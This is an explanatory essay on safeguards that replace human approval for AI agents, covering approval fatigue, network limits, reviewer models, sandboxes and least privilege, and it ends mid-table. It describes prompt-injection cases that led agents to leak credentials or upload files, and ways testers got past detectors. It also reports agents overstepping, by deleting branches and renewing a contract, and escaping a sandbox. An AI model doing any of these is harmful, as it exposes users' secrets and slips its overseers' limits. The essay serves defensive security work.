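# Compensating controls for AI agents that run without human approval

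## What per-action approval does, and why some agents run without it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It can read files, run commands, change data and contact other services. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine it works on, and a tool call is a request by the model to use a tool. Many harnesses hold back the riskier tool calls until a person accepts them, which is called per-action approval. This requires someone to be there to answer, and often nobody is. Some agents run overnight on a schedule or inside the pipelines that build and test software, and some make requests faster than anyone could read them.

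An organisation that runs an agent without per-action approval needs other safeguards, which security standards call compensating controls. It is hard to decide which of these are good enough, partly because approval itself seems to protect less in practice than in theory.

### One run of a coding agent

Suppose that customers of an online shop get the wrong total whenever they type a discount code in lower case. A developer gives a customer's bug report to a coding agent and asks for a fix. The harness sends the model the request, the report and a description of the available tools. The model cannot read or change the code directly, so it replies with a tool call, such as a search for the word "discount". The harness runs the search and sends back the matching lines. The model then makes further tool calls to read a file, change four lines in it and run the shop's tests with a shell command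 (a typed instruction to the operating system). If a test fails, the model tries another edit. Once the tests pass, it saves its changes on a branch (a parallel copy of the code), uploads the branch and opens a pull request, also called a change request, so that a colleague can review the fix before it goes live.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched, it needed a person's approval by default for every file write and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that reads did not need approval. In the shop's case, the search would run at once, and the harness would then stop for approval before the edit, the test command and the upload.

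Anyone who can file a bug report can put text in front of the model, and that text may contain instructions, such as to send the contents of the settings file to a certain address in order to reproduce the error. If the model follows them, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, and a shop's settings file may well hold the password to its database. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which presents recommendations from the company's AI Red Team, treats this indirect route as the primary threat to coding agents. Hostile text can also arrive in a code repository, in the history of past changes, in a file of standing instructions for the agent or in the reply of an outside tool. Coding agents usually run commands with the same permissions as the person who started them, so an attacker who steers the agent can use those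 permissions.

Agents also do damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. Another uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations (changes to the structure of the data) on a live database. In each case the model took initiative its user did not intend. A colleague who reviews the finished pull request may not see such actions, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret without leaving a trace in the final code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

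### The four jobs of an approval prompt

In an approval prompt, the harness displays the proposed action and waits for a yes or a no. This pause serves four separate purposes, and a substitute control may serve one of them well and another not at all.

Per-action approval holds an action until a person approves it, so a rejected deletion needs no repair. This is a large advantage over controls that detect trouble afterwards. Designers choose which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an environment for running scientific computations with agents. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without approval. Writes elsewhere in the user's home directory always require approval, because the agent could change its own permissions by editing its configuration or the file of commands that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Submitting a computation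 also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

An approval prompt also lets a person check whether an action is what they wanted, not just whether it is allowed. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user presumably had permission to delete those branches but may have meant only the local copies. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that agents did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested. Fixed permissions cannot easily prevent these problems, because whether an action is right depends on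 what the user meant by a particular request.

Per-action approval also records who authorised what. *PegasusAI Studio* treats the link between an agent's actions and a user as a matter of identity, separate from approval. Approving a particular command adds a record that this user accepted this action, so after an incident it is possible to tell who made the decision as well as whose account the agent used. The record is less informative when the harness offers a "don't ask again" button, since one decision may then cover hundreds of commands. NVIDIA recommends against storing approvals at all for actions that break the agent's isolation. If a user lets the agent change a start-up file for a good reason and that approval is stored, an attacker could later use it to change the file again.

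Finally, the prompt brings the person back to the run at a moment when they can refuse, redirect or end it. Refusing a single call may achieve little, since agents by design look for another path after a denial. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that users can see it as a severe violation of trust when an agent keeps pushing for something they already refused. So the useful power is to halt the run, which does not strictly need a prompt because a person watching the screen can press stop at any time.

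### When nobody can answer

The plainest case is the unattended run, in which no one is available to approve actions. Many organisations want to start a large task and walk away, which frequent prompts make impossible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions the company Nuro, whose research agents work through the night and deliver finished pull requests by morning. Similarly, in pipeline runs, a new commit or a timer starts the agent, and there is no window in which a prompt could appear. Claude Code has a "headless" mode for such uses. In an ordinary session, its automated check hands over to a human after refusing three actions in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic explains that in headless mode the harness ends the process instead, because there is no one to hand over to.

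A different problem arises when a main agent passes part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent's harness puts the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally go, so every task looks fully authorised to the subagent, including one the main agent made up. Even if an approval prompt did reach a person, they would have to work out how the request arose before they could compare it with what they had asked for. Many experienced users supervise by watching a run and stepping in when it drifts, but Anthropic expects this to be much less effective with several agents at once.

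Sometimes a person is present but gets too many requests to review. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, describes people who switch off all prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in one session. Standing rules help somewhat, because a user can allow or forbid a class of commands once. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) observes that an "ask" rule still leaves the user to decide on each covered action while the agent runs. In an unattended run, an "ask" rule has to either allow or refuse the action.

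In the last case, the user cannot judge the command shown. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. A developer may recognise that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in the current folder and its subfolders. The company concluded that non-technical office workers should not have to interpret such commands, and that administrators should set an absolute boundary instead. Technical users have a milder form of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format, and that some products ask only whether to allow "this action". Even a short command such as `python3 setup.py` can look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which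 an expert cannot judge without opening the script.

If nobody is available to approve an agent's actions, another control has to replace the approval prompt, or the agent should not run. When the problem is that a person gets too many prompts, or unreadable ones, the organisation could also prompt less often and show more information each time.

### What counts as a compensating control

The term "compensating control" comes from information security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines compensating controls as security and privacy controls that an organisation uses in place of those in its prescribed baseline and that "provide equivalent or comparable protection". NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out the baselines and the conditions for substitution. A compensating control is appropriate when an organisation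 has had to drop a baseline control but still needs its protection to bring risk down to an acceptable level. The organisation has to explain why it could not implement the original control and how the substitute meets the requirement, and it has to assess and accept the risk of the substitution. NIST gives the example of a small firm without enough staff to divide sensitive duties between people, which might instead use more frequent audits, targeted training or stricter personnel screening. It may take several controls to make up for one.

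A stricter version appears in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, the rulebook for organisations that handle payment cards. Its version 4.0.1 allows a compensating control only where a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint prevents an organisation from meeting a requirement as stated. The control must then

- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement;
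- provide a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the requirement addressed;
- go "above and beyond" the other requirements of the standard;
- address whatever additional risk comes from not following the requirement;
- work now and in the future, since nothing can compensate for a task that somebody failed to perform two quarters ago.

The standard illustrates the third of these tests with passwords. Administrators' passwords must be encrypted in transit so that nobody can intercept them. An organisation that cannot encrypt them may not use its rules on password complexity or on locking out intruders as a substitute, because those rules don't prevent interception and the standard already requires them. By contrast, an organisation waiting for a supplier's security update could separate the vulnerable system from the rest of the network, let only the necessary devices connect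 to it, and monitor all traffic that reaches it.

NIST and the PCI Security Standards Council differ on what excuses an organisation from the original control. NIST accepts that a control may be technically infeasible, not cost-effective or harmful to the organisation's mission, though it adds that compensating controls are not a way to avoid requirements. The Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* is stricter. It reserves compensating controls for organisations that are unable to meet a requirement, and provides a separate route for those that would rather meet it differently. In their slides *All About INFI*, Council staff members O'Connor and Bloomfield say that business convenience is not a constraint and that poor planning is not a valid reason.

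NIST and the Council wrote these tests with other controls in mind, so applying them to AI agents is an analogy, though it seems a useful one. Having to respond to alerts at three in the morning is a real constraint, but if a team turned its prompts off because they were tiresome, a card-industry assessor would probably call that a preference. In the shop's case, a colleague's review of the pull request fails the "above and beyond" test because the shop already required that review before it had an agent. More importantly, the review covers the code and not the commands the agent ran while writing it, so it can't substitute for approving those commands, just as a complex password is no substitute for an encrypted one. NIST also requires that the protection still be needed. If an agent can only read public documents and write a draft into an empty folder, an approver may have nothing to protect,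 in which case no compensating control is needed.

### How well approval works in practice

Judging whether other controls give "comparable protection" requires some idea of how much protection approval gives. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many people click through by reflex.

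The approval rate alone cannot establish that, because most requests may be harmless, as Anthropic itself says is likely. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 30 deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 970, a rate of 97%. A bored reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, and catches on average about one of the dangerous ones. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake or for some other reason, then

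approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

The telemetry gives the left-hand side of the equation but none of the three unknowns. The unknown that matters for security is *c*, the catch rate, and measuring it requires requests that the investigator knows are dangerous.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published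 the result to support its decision to replace manual prompts by default with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact percentage probably does not apply to a bank's engineers working on the bank's systems. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the drop within a session, since it was equally artificial throughout.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, though none of it measures the catch rate directly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and give their agents more freedom, but the survey cannot establish this. The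 survey also relies on self-reports, and its sample was not meant to represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues also review earlier research, mostly from outside software development. It found that people do not always understand the permission requests they are shown, give less attention to repeated warnings over time, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

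The fullest record of how reviewers change with experience concerns pull requests, a related kind of approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written ones in the same repositories fell over the same months.

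Reviewers may have become more approving because they learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good, and the agents did receive updates during the period. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and concede that they cannot rule this out. They still favour habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also began to comment less. A reviewer whose trust had merely grown, they argue, would approve more but look just as hard. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and it can be sensible to look less hard at a source with a good record. Reviews also did not get quicker. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute to longer queues. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly cautions that repeated approval of action prompts may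 reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Many users have stopped answering prompts one by one. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have been supervising the run as a whole instead of each step. Anthropic regards this as fallible too, because noticing that an agent is drifting takes technical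 knowledge and attention.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reported cases of things going wrong, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). People tend to report failures, not the prompts that prevented them, so these counts are weak evidence of how often approval works. They are consistent with the view that the design of prompts is as much to blame as the people who answer them.

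Another of Anthropic's figures supports that view. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, the people who approve nearly every command are evidently willing to read a request and refuse it when they can understand it and aren't asked every minute.

### What to compare a substitute with

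A substitute should therefore be compared with approval as people practise it. No candidate can match an imaginary reviewer who reads every command and is never wrong, and an organisation that sets that standard will probably keep prompts that nobody reads. Anthropic reasons this way about its own automated check. The check is a substantial improvement for someone who has switched all prompts off, but arguably a step back for someone who approves every action with care. The company does not offer it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

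Practice differs between teams, though, and the comparison is easy to abuse. A team that approves everything unread could argue that any filter is an improvement. That argument fails the card industry's first test, which measures a compensating control against the intent and rigour of the requirement, not the organisation's habits. A sensible reading is that a substitute must cover all four jobs and have a lower error rate than the team's approvals have in practice. Where a team carefully reviews a few actions, such as changes to a live payment system, the substitute must beat that review's error rate on those actions.

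The evidence of inattention also mainly concerns one function of approval, checking actions against what the user wanted. When a tired developer clicks yes, there is still a record of who authorised the action, and the run still pauses at a point where someone could end it. An automated filter might catch many more dangerous commands than that developer, but no person would have authorised the commands it let through, and no one would be watching to stop the run.

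## Rank the candidate controls by how they would fail

The shop in the earlier example could protect its database password by adding a line to the agent's standing instructions that forbids sending passwords to outside addresses. Or it could configure the network so that the agent's machine can connect only to the code-hosting site and the company's own package server. The instruction is an advisory control, which makes a bad action less likely but depends on the model to comply. The network rule is an enforced control, because software outside the model applies it regardless of the model's output. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, makes the same distinction and says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

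*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how reliably three commercial models followed a standing instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models ruled on 150 proposed operations, five times each, and together permitted 78.1% of the dangerous ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation, while the other two required confirmation even for legitimate deletions inside the agent's own folder. Across repeats of the same case, a model's answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

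A reviewer model, which judges proposed actions in place of a person, belongs with the advisory controls. Even if the harness strictly enforces its verdict, the verdict is still a model's output.

### Six tests

No standard ranks controls for agents by a common set of tests. The six tests below combine points that vendors, safety engineers and experimenters make separately.

- Is the control enforced outside the agent's reach?
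- Does it act before the effect?
- Does it hold whether the cause is a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker?
- How many routes to the harm does it cover?
- Does it fail independently of the other controls?
- How much legitimate work does it block?

The shop's instruction fails the test of enforcement. The network rule may fail it too, because an agent that can run commands can often reach the harness, the software around the model. If the rule is a setting in a file the agent can edit, the agent can loosen it. If the harness applies the rule by inspecting tool calls, it cannot monitor what happens after a call starts another program, which is why NVIDIA recommends that the operating system set the limits. The network rule passes only if it is enforced on equipment that the agent cannot configure.

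The two controls differ little in timing, since both are meant to stop the password before it leaves. A log would do worse. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned tool reply has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Acting late matters less when the effect is reversible, so a backup is a reasonable control for deleted files but doesn't help with a leaked password.

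The controls differ sharply in what causes them to fail. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which an employee received a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences depend on what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. A network rule would have blocked the connection regardless of who asked. An instruction to the model probably helps most against the model's honest mistakes and least against someone who writes text to defeat it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that its testers often succeeded by telling agents they were speaking to an administrator or to someone who was debugging.

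The instruction applies to more kinds of leak than the network rule, which stops only connections to unlisted addresses. It also covers a password written into a pull request or pasted into a chat, as well as one sent by web request. When network limits blocked NVIDIA's testers from stealing credentials directly, they persuaded the agents to show the credentials in the chat window. Neither control would have prevented the branch deletions recorded in Anthropic's incident log.

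Two controls are worth more than one only if the same event is unlikely to defeat both. One persuasive paragraph can defeat both an instruction and a reviewer model. *DataSentinel*, a detector described in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), is a subtler case. It asks a second model to repeat a secret key after reading suspect text, on the assumption that a hijacked model won't. This was nearly perfect against existing attacks, but the key and the hostile text are in the same input, so an attacker can get the model to both return the key and carry out the injected task. A network rule does not interpret the text, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. It could still fail together with a sandbox if one administrator misconfigured both.

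Finally, the network rule will sometimes block a good fix, such as one that needs a software package from an unlisted site, and at night nobody is there to make an exception. The instruction interferes less with legitimate work, though the two cautious models in Jing's test show that it still interferes somewhat. This also affects security, because OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools.

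Adding these results into a score would be a mistake. The network rule does worse than the instruction on coverage and cost, but it is a much better control for the password because only the network rule still works after someone has manipulated the model. Coverage matters mainly when choosing which other controls to use with it.

### What two older rankings contribute

Workplace safety has had a ranking of this kind for a long time. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, puts five kinds of protection in order of general effectiveness:

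1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by redesigning a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink for solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people with barriers, ventilation or modified equipment.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on access to dangerous areas.
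5. Protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, is worn by the worker.

The top three rank higher because they work without much human effort, while the bottom two need constant attention from workers and supervisors. NIOSH also says that a good engineering control is part of the original design, blocks the hazard at the source, prevents users from tampering with it, needs little action from them, and does not get in the way of the work. Three of the six tests closely resemble items on that list.

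For an agent, elimination means taking away a tool or a credential. Substitution might mean letting the agent open a pull request instead of changing the live site, and engineering controls are sandboxes and network rules. Per-action approval is an administrative control, since it works only while people pay attention. An organisation that loses approval has therefore lost a fourth-level control, and may be able to replace it with one from a higher level. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution are the hardest controls to fit into an existing process and may be cheapest at the design stage, which is a reason to settle an agent's access before anyone builds a workflow around it.

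The analogy to workplace safety doesn't fit reviewer models well. The hierarchy would class them as engineering controls because they need no human effort, but they share the unreliability of the agent they guard. An agent may also look for a way around its controls, which a chemical under a ventilation hood doesn't do. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and says that more capable models are better at finding paths nobody thought to block.

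*Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, rates 37 strategies as essential, excellent, very good, good or limited. It also lists each strategy's likely resistance from users, upfront cost and maintenance cost. Letting only approved programs run is rated essential despite its high upfront cost. Teaching users to avoid phishing also has a high upfront cost but is rated only good. Antivirus software that recognises known malware is cheap and rated limited.

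Eight strategies have the top rating, "essential". Four prevent malicious software from arriving or running, three limit how far an incident spreads, and one, regular backups, helps with recovery. No detection strategy is rated essential, which fits the preference for controls that act early. Backups are the exception, for damage that an organisation can undo.

The order also depends on the threat. The Australian Signals Directorate would start with prevention if the threat is a foreign intelligence service, with recovery if it is ransomware, and with limits on portable storage and outgoing messages if it is an employee stealing data. An earlier edition of its guidance numbered the strategies from top to bottom, but some readers misinterpreted the numbers, so the agency replaced them with a separate order for each threat. Organisations work down the ratings until the remaining risk is acceptable.

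The agency's ratings of individual controls do not transfer to agents. Allowing only approved programs works well on an office computer, but a coding agent writes and runs new programs as part of its job. Agents therefore have to rely more on sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic, which the agency rates only "very good" for ordinary computers.

The ratings are also old, though the method of rating strategies by threat and listing their costs has aged better than the entries. The Australian Signals Directorate still lists the page, which is dated 1 February 2017 and includes advice on uninstalling Flash. The eight essential strategies became a separate framework, the Essential Eight, which the agency plans to retire within two years, according to Cyber Daily's *ASD says it will retire the Essential Eight within next 2 years* (2026). A broader "Essentials" series will replace it, with separate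 coverage of areas such as office IT, industrial systems and cloud services. The agency says work already done will remain relevant, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*.

### How three companies order controls for agents

NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published guidance on which controls matter most. NVIDIA has done so twice.

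| Guidance | What comes first | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA on sandboxing | Limits on network connections, on writes outside the project folder and on changes to configuration files | Limits on reading files, virtual machines, approval for exceptions, keeping secrets away from the agent, regular rebuilding of the sandbox |
| NVIDIA in *Four Ways* | Control over who may use the agent, then sandboxing, network limits and protection of secrets | Approved package sources, fewer tools, less storage, and last of all newer models, particularly as reviewers |
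| Anthropic | The environment: sandboxes, virtual machines, file and network boundaries | The model: instructions, training and classifiers |
| OpenAI | Enforced limits as close as possible to the effect | Reviewer models and other advisory checks, never alone |

The three companies agree on the main point, that limits outside the model should be the main defense. The differences between NVIDIA's lists come mostly from the agents its testers examined. *Four Ways* draws largely on agents connected to a company chat system, several of which held one person's credentials and obeyed anyone on the internal network. Restricting access to those agents was an obvious place to start, and the testers found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored strangers. An agent that starts on a timer has no chat window, but it still matters who can influence it. In the shop's case, that includes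 everyone who can file a bug report.

### Network limits or authorisation at the affected system

NVIDIA makes network limits mandatory because agents run arbitrary code. A limit enforced beneath the application covers every process, however it started, and blocking unknown destinations prevents an attacker without a further exploit from stealing data or controlling the machine remotely. NVIDIA reports that when network rules were tight, its testers had to do everything through the agent, coaxing it and restarting when it began to refuse, and their attacks became slower and less reliable.

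OpenAI puts more emphasis on authorisation at the affected system, where the payment service, database or code repository itself checks what this agent may do for this task, because much harm happens over permitted connections. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices can keep moving. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but renewing the contract is a new legal commitment and not part of the task. A network filter would allow the request because it uses an approved connection. A spending limit in the payment system might not block it either, so OpenAI also wants an independent decision before any new commitment. In an unattended run, the renewal would be refused until someone could review it in the morning.

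Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed that address. In one incident, an attacker planted a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter let the data through because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as granting access to every function available there.

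The receiving server could not have prevented the upload, because the request looked like any other customer's request with a valid key. Only the machine running the agent had the information about which account the session belonged to. Anthropic therefore added a check there that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so that authorisation happens at the network boundary.

Which control to add first therefore depends on who runs the system the agent connects to. A company can set its own payment service to reject a transfer, but it has no control over whether an attacker's server accepts a password the agent sends. For a coding agent on a machine full of secrets, network limits come first. For an agent that moves money through two or three approved services, authorisation at those services is more effective. OpenAI describes the two controls as complementary, and an agent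 that can both leak data and change records needs both.

### How much weight a reviewer model deserves

The companies disagree more about reviewer models. NVIDIA puts better reviewers at the bottom of its list and says that reviewers do not close any of the gaps its testers exploited. Installing a package or running a test is normal work for a coding agent, so a reviewer is likely to allow it, yet either command can run an attacker's code. The testers also wore agents down with a series of requests that each looked reasonable given the one before.

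Anthropic relies on a reviewer much more, and built one into Claude Code to reduce approval fatigue. It argues that the model layer has to compensate where environmental limits are unavailable, as they often are on a developer's own machine. It also accepts that a check that catches roughly 83% of overeager actions cannot be the only control. OpenAI gives the reviewer the narrower job of noticing ambiguity and recommending that a person look.

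NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree here partly because they have different failures in mind. NVIDIA's evidence comes from skilled people with time to attack, while Anthropic's figure concerns an agent that goes beyond its instructions without any attacker. Permissions cannot settle what a user meant by "clean up old branches", so a model or person has to interpret the request. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally for letting models and people make some judgements inside an enforced design, provided that they receive structured information and a narrow question. This seems right for errors of interpretation, where no enforced control can replace the reviewer, but it is a poor reason to trust the same reviewer against hostile text.

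Commercial interest may also have influenced these sources. NVIDIA includes its own product among the sandboxes it recommends, and Anthropic sells the agent that its reviewer makes more convenient to use.

### What the rankings rest on

None of these orderings comes from a controlled comparison. NVIDIA reports six months of attacks on "multiple AI agents" but doesn't give success rates with and without each control. Anthropic draws on usage data, vulnerability reports and unusually detailed accounts of incidents in its own products. OpenAI's guide adapts established security practice and illustrates it with invented examples. The Australian Signals Directorate based its ratings on incident response and tests of government organisations' defences. Such experience is good evidence of how a control fails, but poor evidence of how much one control adds to another.

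Researchers have begun to compare controls directly. The comparison closest to what a security team would want is in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026). They tested prompt-based defences, four versions of a rule-based monitor, human approval and taint tracking (which records whether a session has read untrusted content) on the same 13 tasks. For each control, they checked whether any completed action went beyond what the user's request authorised.

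They tested some of the defences on two small open models, using 156 attacks for each defence and model. Behind the strictest monitor, which allowed only what the task called for, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacks and the larger in 84%. The monitor let through 1.3% of attacks with the smaller model and 7.7% with the larger. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector model reduced the share of attacks that the models followed to 12% for the smaller and 0% for the larger, so these advisory defences did better than the monitor with the larger model. However, the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the defences.

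In simulation, an attacker with up to 25 attempts defeated every prompt-based defence 100% of the time and the strict monitor 8% of the time. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation assumes that prompt-based defences weaken with each attempt, and results from the larger real model contradicted this assumption. Nasr and colleagues, cited by Aljumaily and colleagues, provide better support for the same conclusion. They found that attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 recently published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

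The simulation of human approval is more informative, even though no real people took part. The imaginary reviewer begins by catching 90% of bad requests, far more than Anthropic's paid testers did. With no monitor in front of this reviewer, a fully compromised model still completed a severe action in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer never tired, and in all of them under more realistic settings. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of bad requests and an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

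1 − *cⁿ*,

which for *c* = 0.9 and *n* = 25 is about 93%. The same sum applies to a reviewer model, although its errors on similar requests will not be fully independent. A fixed cap on requests per run keeps *n* small, and that cap is itself an enforced control.

The study also shows that adding another layer of control does not always add protection. Adding human approval for severe actions behind the strict monitor changed none of the attack results, because the monitor had already blocked every action that approval would have covered. Approval helped only when it also covered milder actions in sessions that had read untrusted text.

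Jing compared eight set-ups over 313 test cases, from an agent with no controls to a full system that separates proposing an action from approving and executing it. Attack success fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with the full system, which also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Most steps between set-ups changed several things at once, and only two isolated a single control. One of those two, the final step, added an operating-system sandbox and cut attack success from 30.8% to 7.7%. Most of the sandbox results come from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall rate was similar, but many individual results differed. Because the sandbox was added last, the experiment also doesn't show how much it would reduce attack success on its own.

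*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports a smaller test, with 80 runs on one model. Restricting tools, removing secrets from the environment and checking scripts against a policy each reduced the share of unsafe runs to zero, from between 40% and 100%. Filtering hostile content reduced it only from 90% to 50%. Each control was tested with ten runs before it was added and ten after. Each also faced a different attack, so the filter may have done worse because its attack was the hardest to stop.

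Broader comparisons also favour enforced controls, but show larger drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences acting on the prompt barely helped, while those acting on execution stopped attacks that broke explicit rules. However, the execution defences also refused legitimate work that depended on context, and needed up to three times the computation. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses open-ended tasks, one system-level defence with a fixed plan stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so a control like it would be useless despite passing five of the six tests.

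*INFUSE* (2026) is one clear counterexample. It adapted two well-known system-level defences to an agent that issues free-form shell commands, and neither measurably improved security, though training the model to resist injected instructions did. The paper limits its conclusion about the two defences to its own adaptations, but many coding agents work through this kind of shell, and a rule that has to parse arbitrary commands is weaker than one that controls what the resulting process can reach. *CapLite* (2026) also cites researchers who object that defences outside the model are themselves largely untested against attackers who adapt.

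No published study appears to compare network limits, authorisation at the affected system, a reviewer model and approval by real people against the same adaptive attacks, so any ranking is partly a judgement about which failures are tolerable. For unattended runs, the most defensible order begins with removing access that the task does not need, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have. Enforced limits on the environment and at the affected systems come next, in whichever order suits the harm. Rules and reviewer models then screen the actions that those limits still permit, and delays, monitoring and recovery deal with the mistakes that get through. Instructions to the model take little effort to add at any stage, as long as nobody relies on them to make the agent safe to run.

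## Remove access and authority the task does not need

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Administrators have usually applied this principle once, when they create an account. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, argue that an agent's permissions should instead change with its task, and that any increase should need explicit authorisation. Nobody can authorise an increase during an unattended run, so whoever sets up the run has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and the agent has to stop when it needs more access.

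### From a list of actions to a set of permissions

Removing unneeded access and authority starts with listing every action the agent can complete without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

The list of an agent's access should name effects, such as "delete a remote branch", and every route to each effect, because tool names alone don't show what the agent can do. An agent with a shell, for example, can use any credential on the machine for anything the credential permits. Microsoft's engineers blocked an action in one tool of the Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, but found that the agent could still perform it through another channel. The list should also include authority over other people's access. *A Theory of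 Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that an agent may be unable to read sensitive data but still able to approve someone else's request to read it.

Next, delete every action the task does not need. Then replace the dangerous ones that remain with weaker versions, so that the agent reads where it could have written, proposes a change where it could have merged one, and drafts a message where it could have sent one. Only then is it worth narrowing what is left to particular repositories, records and periods of time. Deletion comes first partly because a permission that no longer exists needs no upkeep. For the shop's discount-code bug, the result might look like this:

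| What the agent could do at first | Does the fix need it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Read every repository the developer can read | Only the shop's own | Read access to one repository |
| Read the settings file with the live database password | No | Settings for a test database with invented customers |
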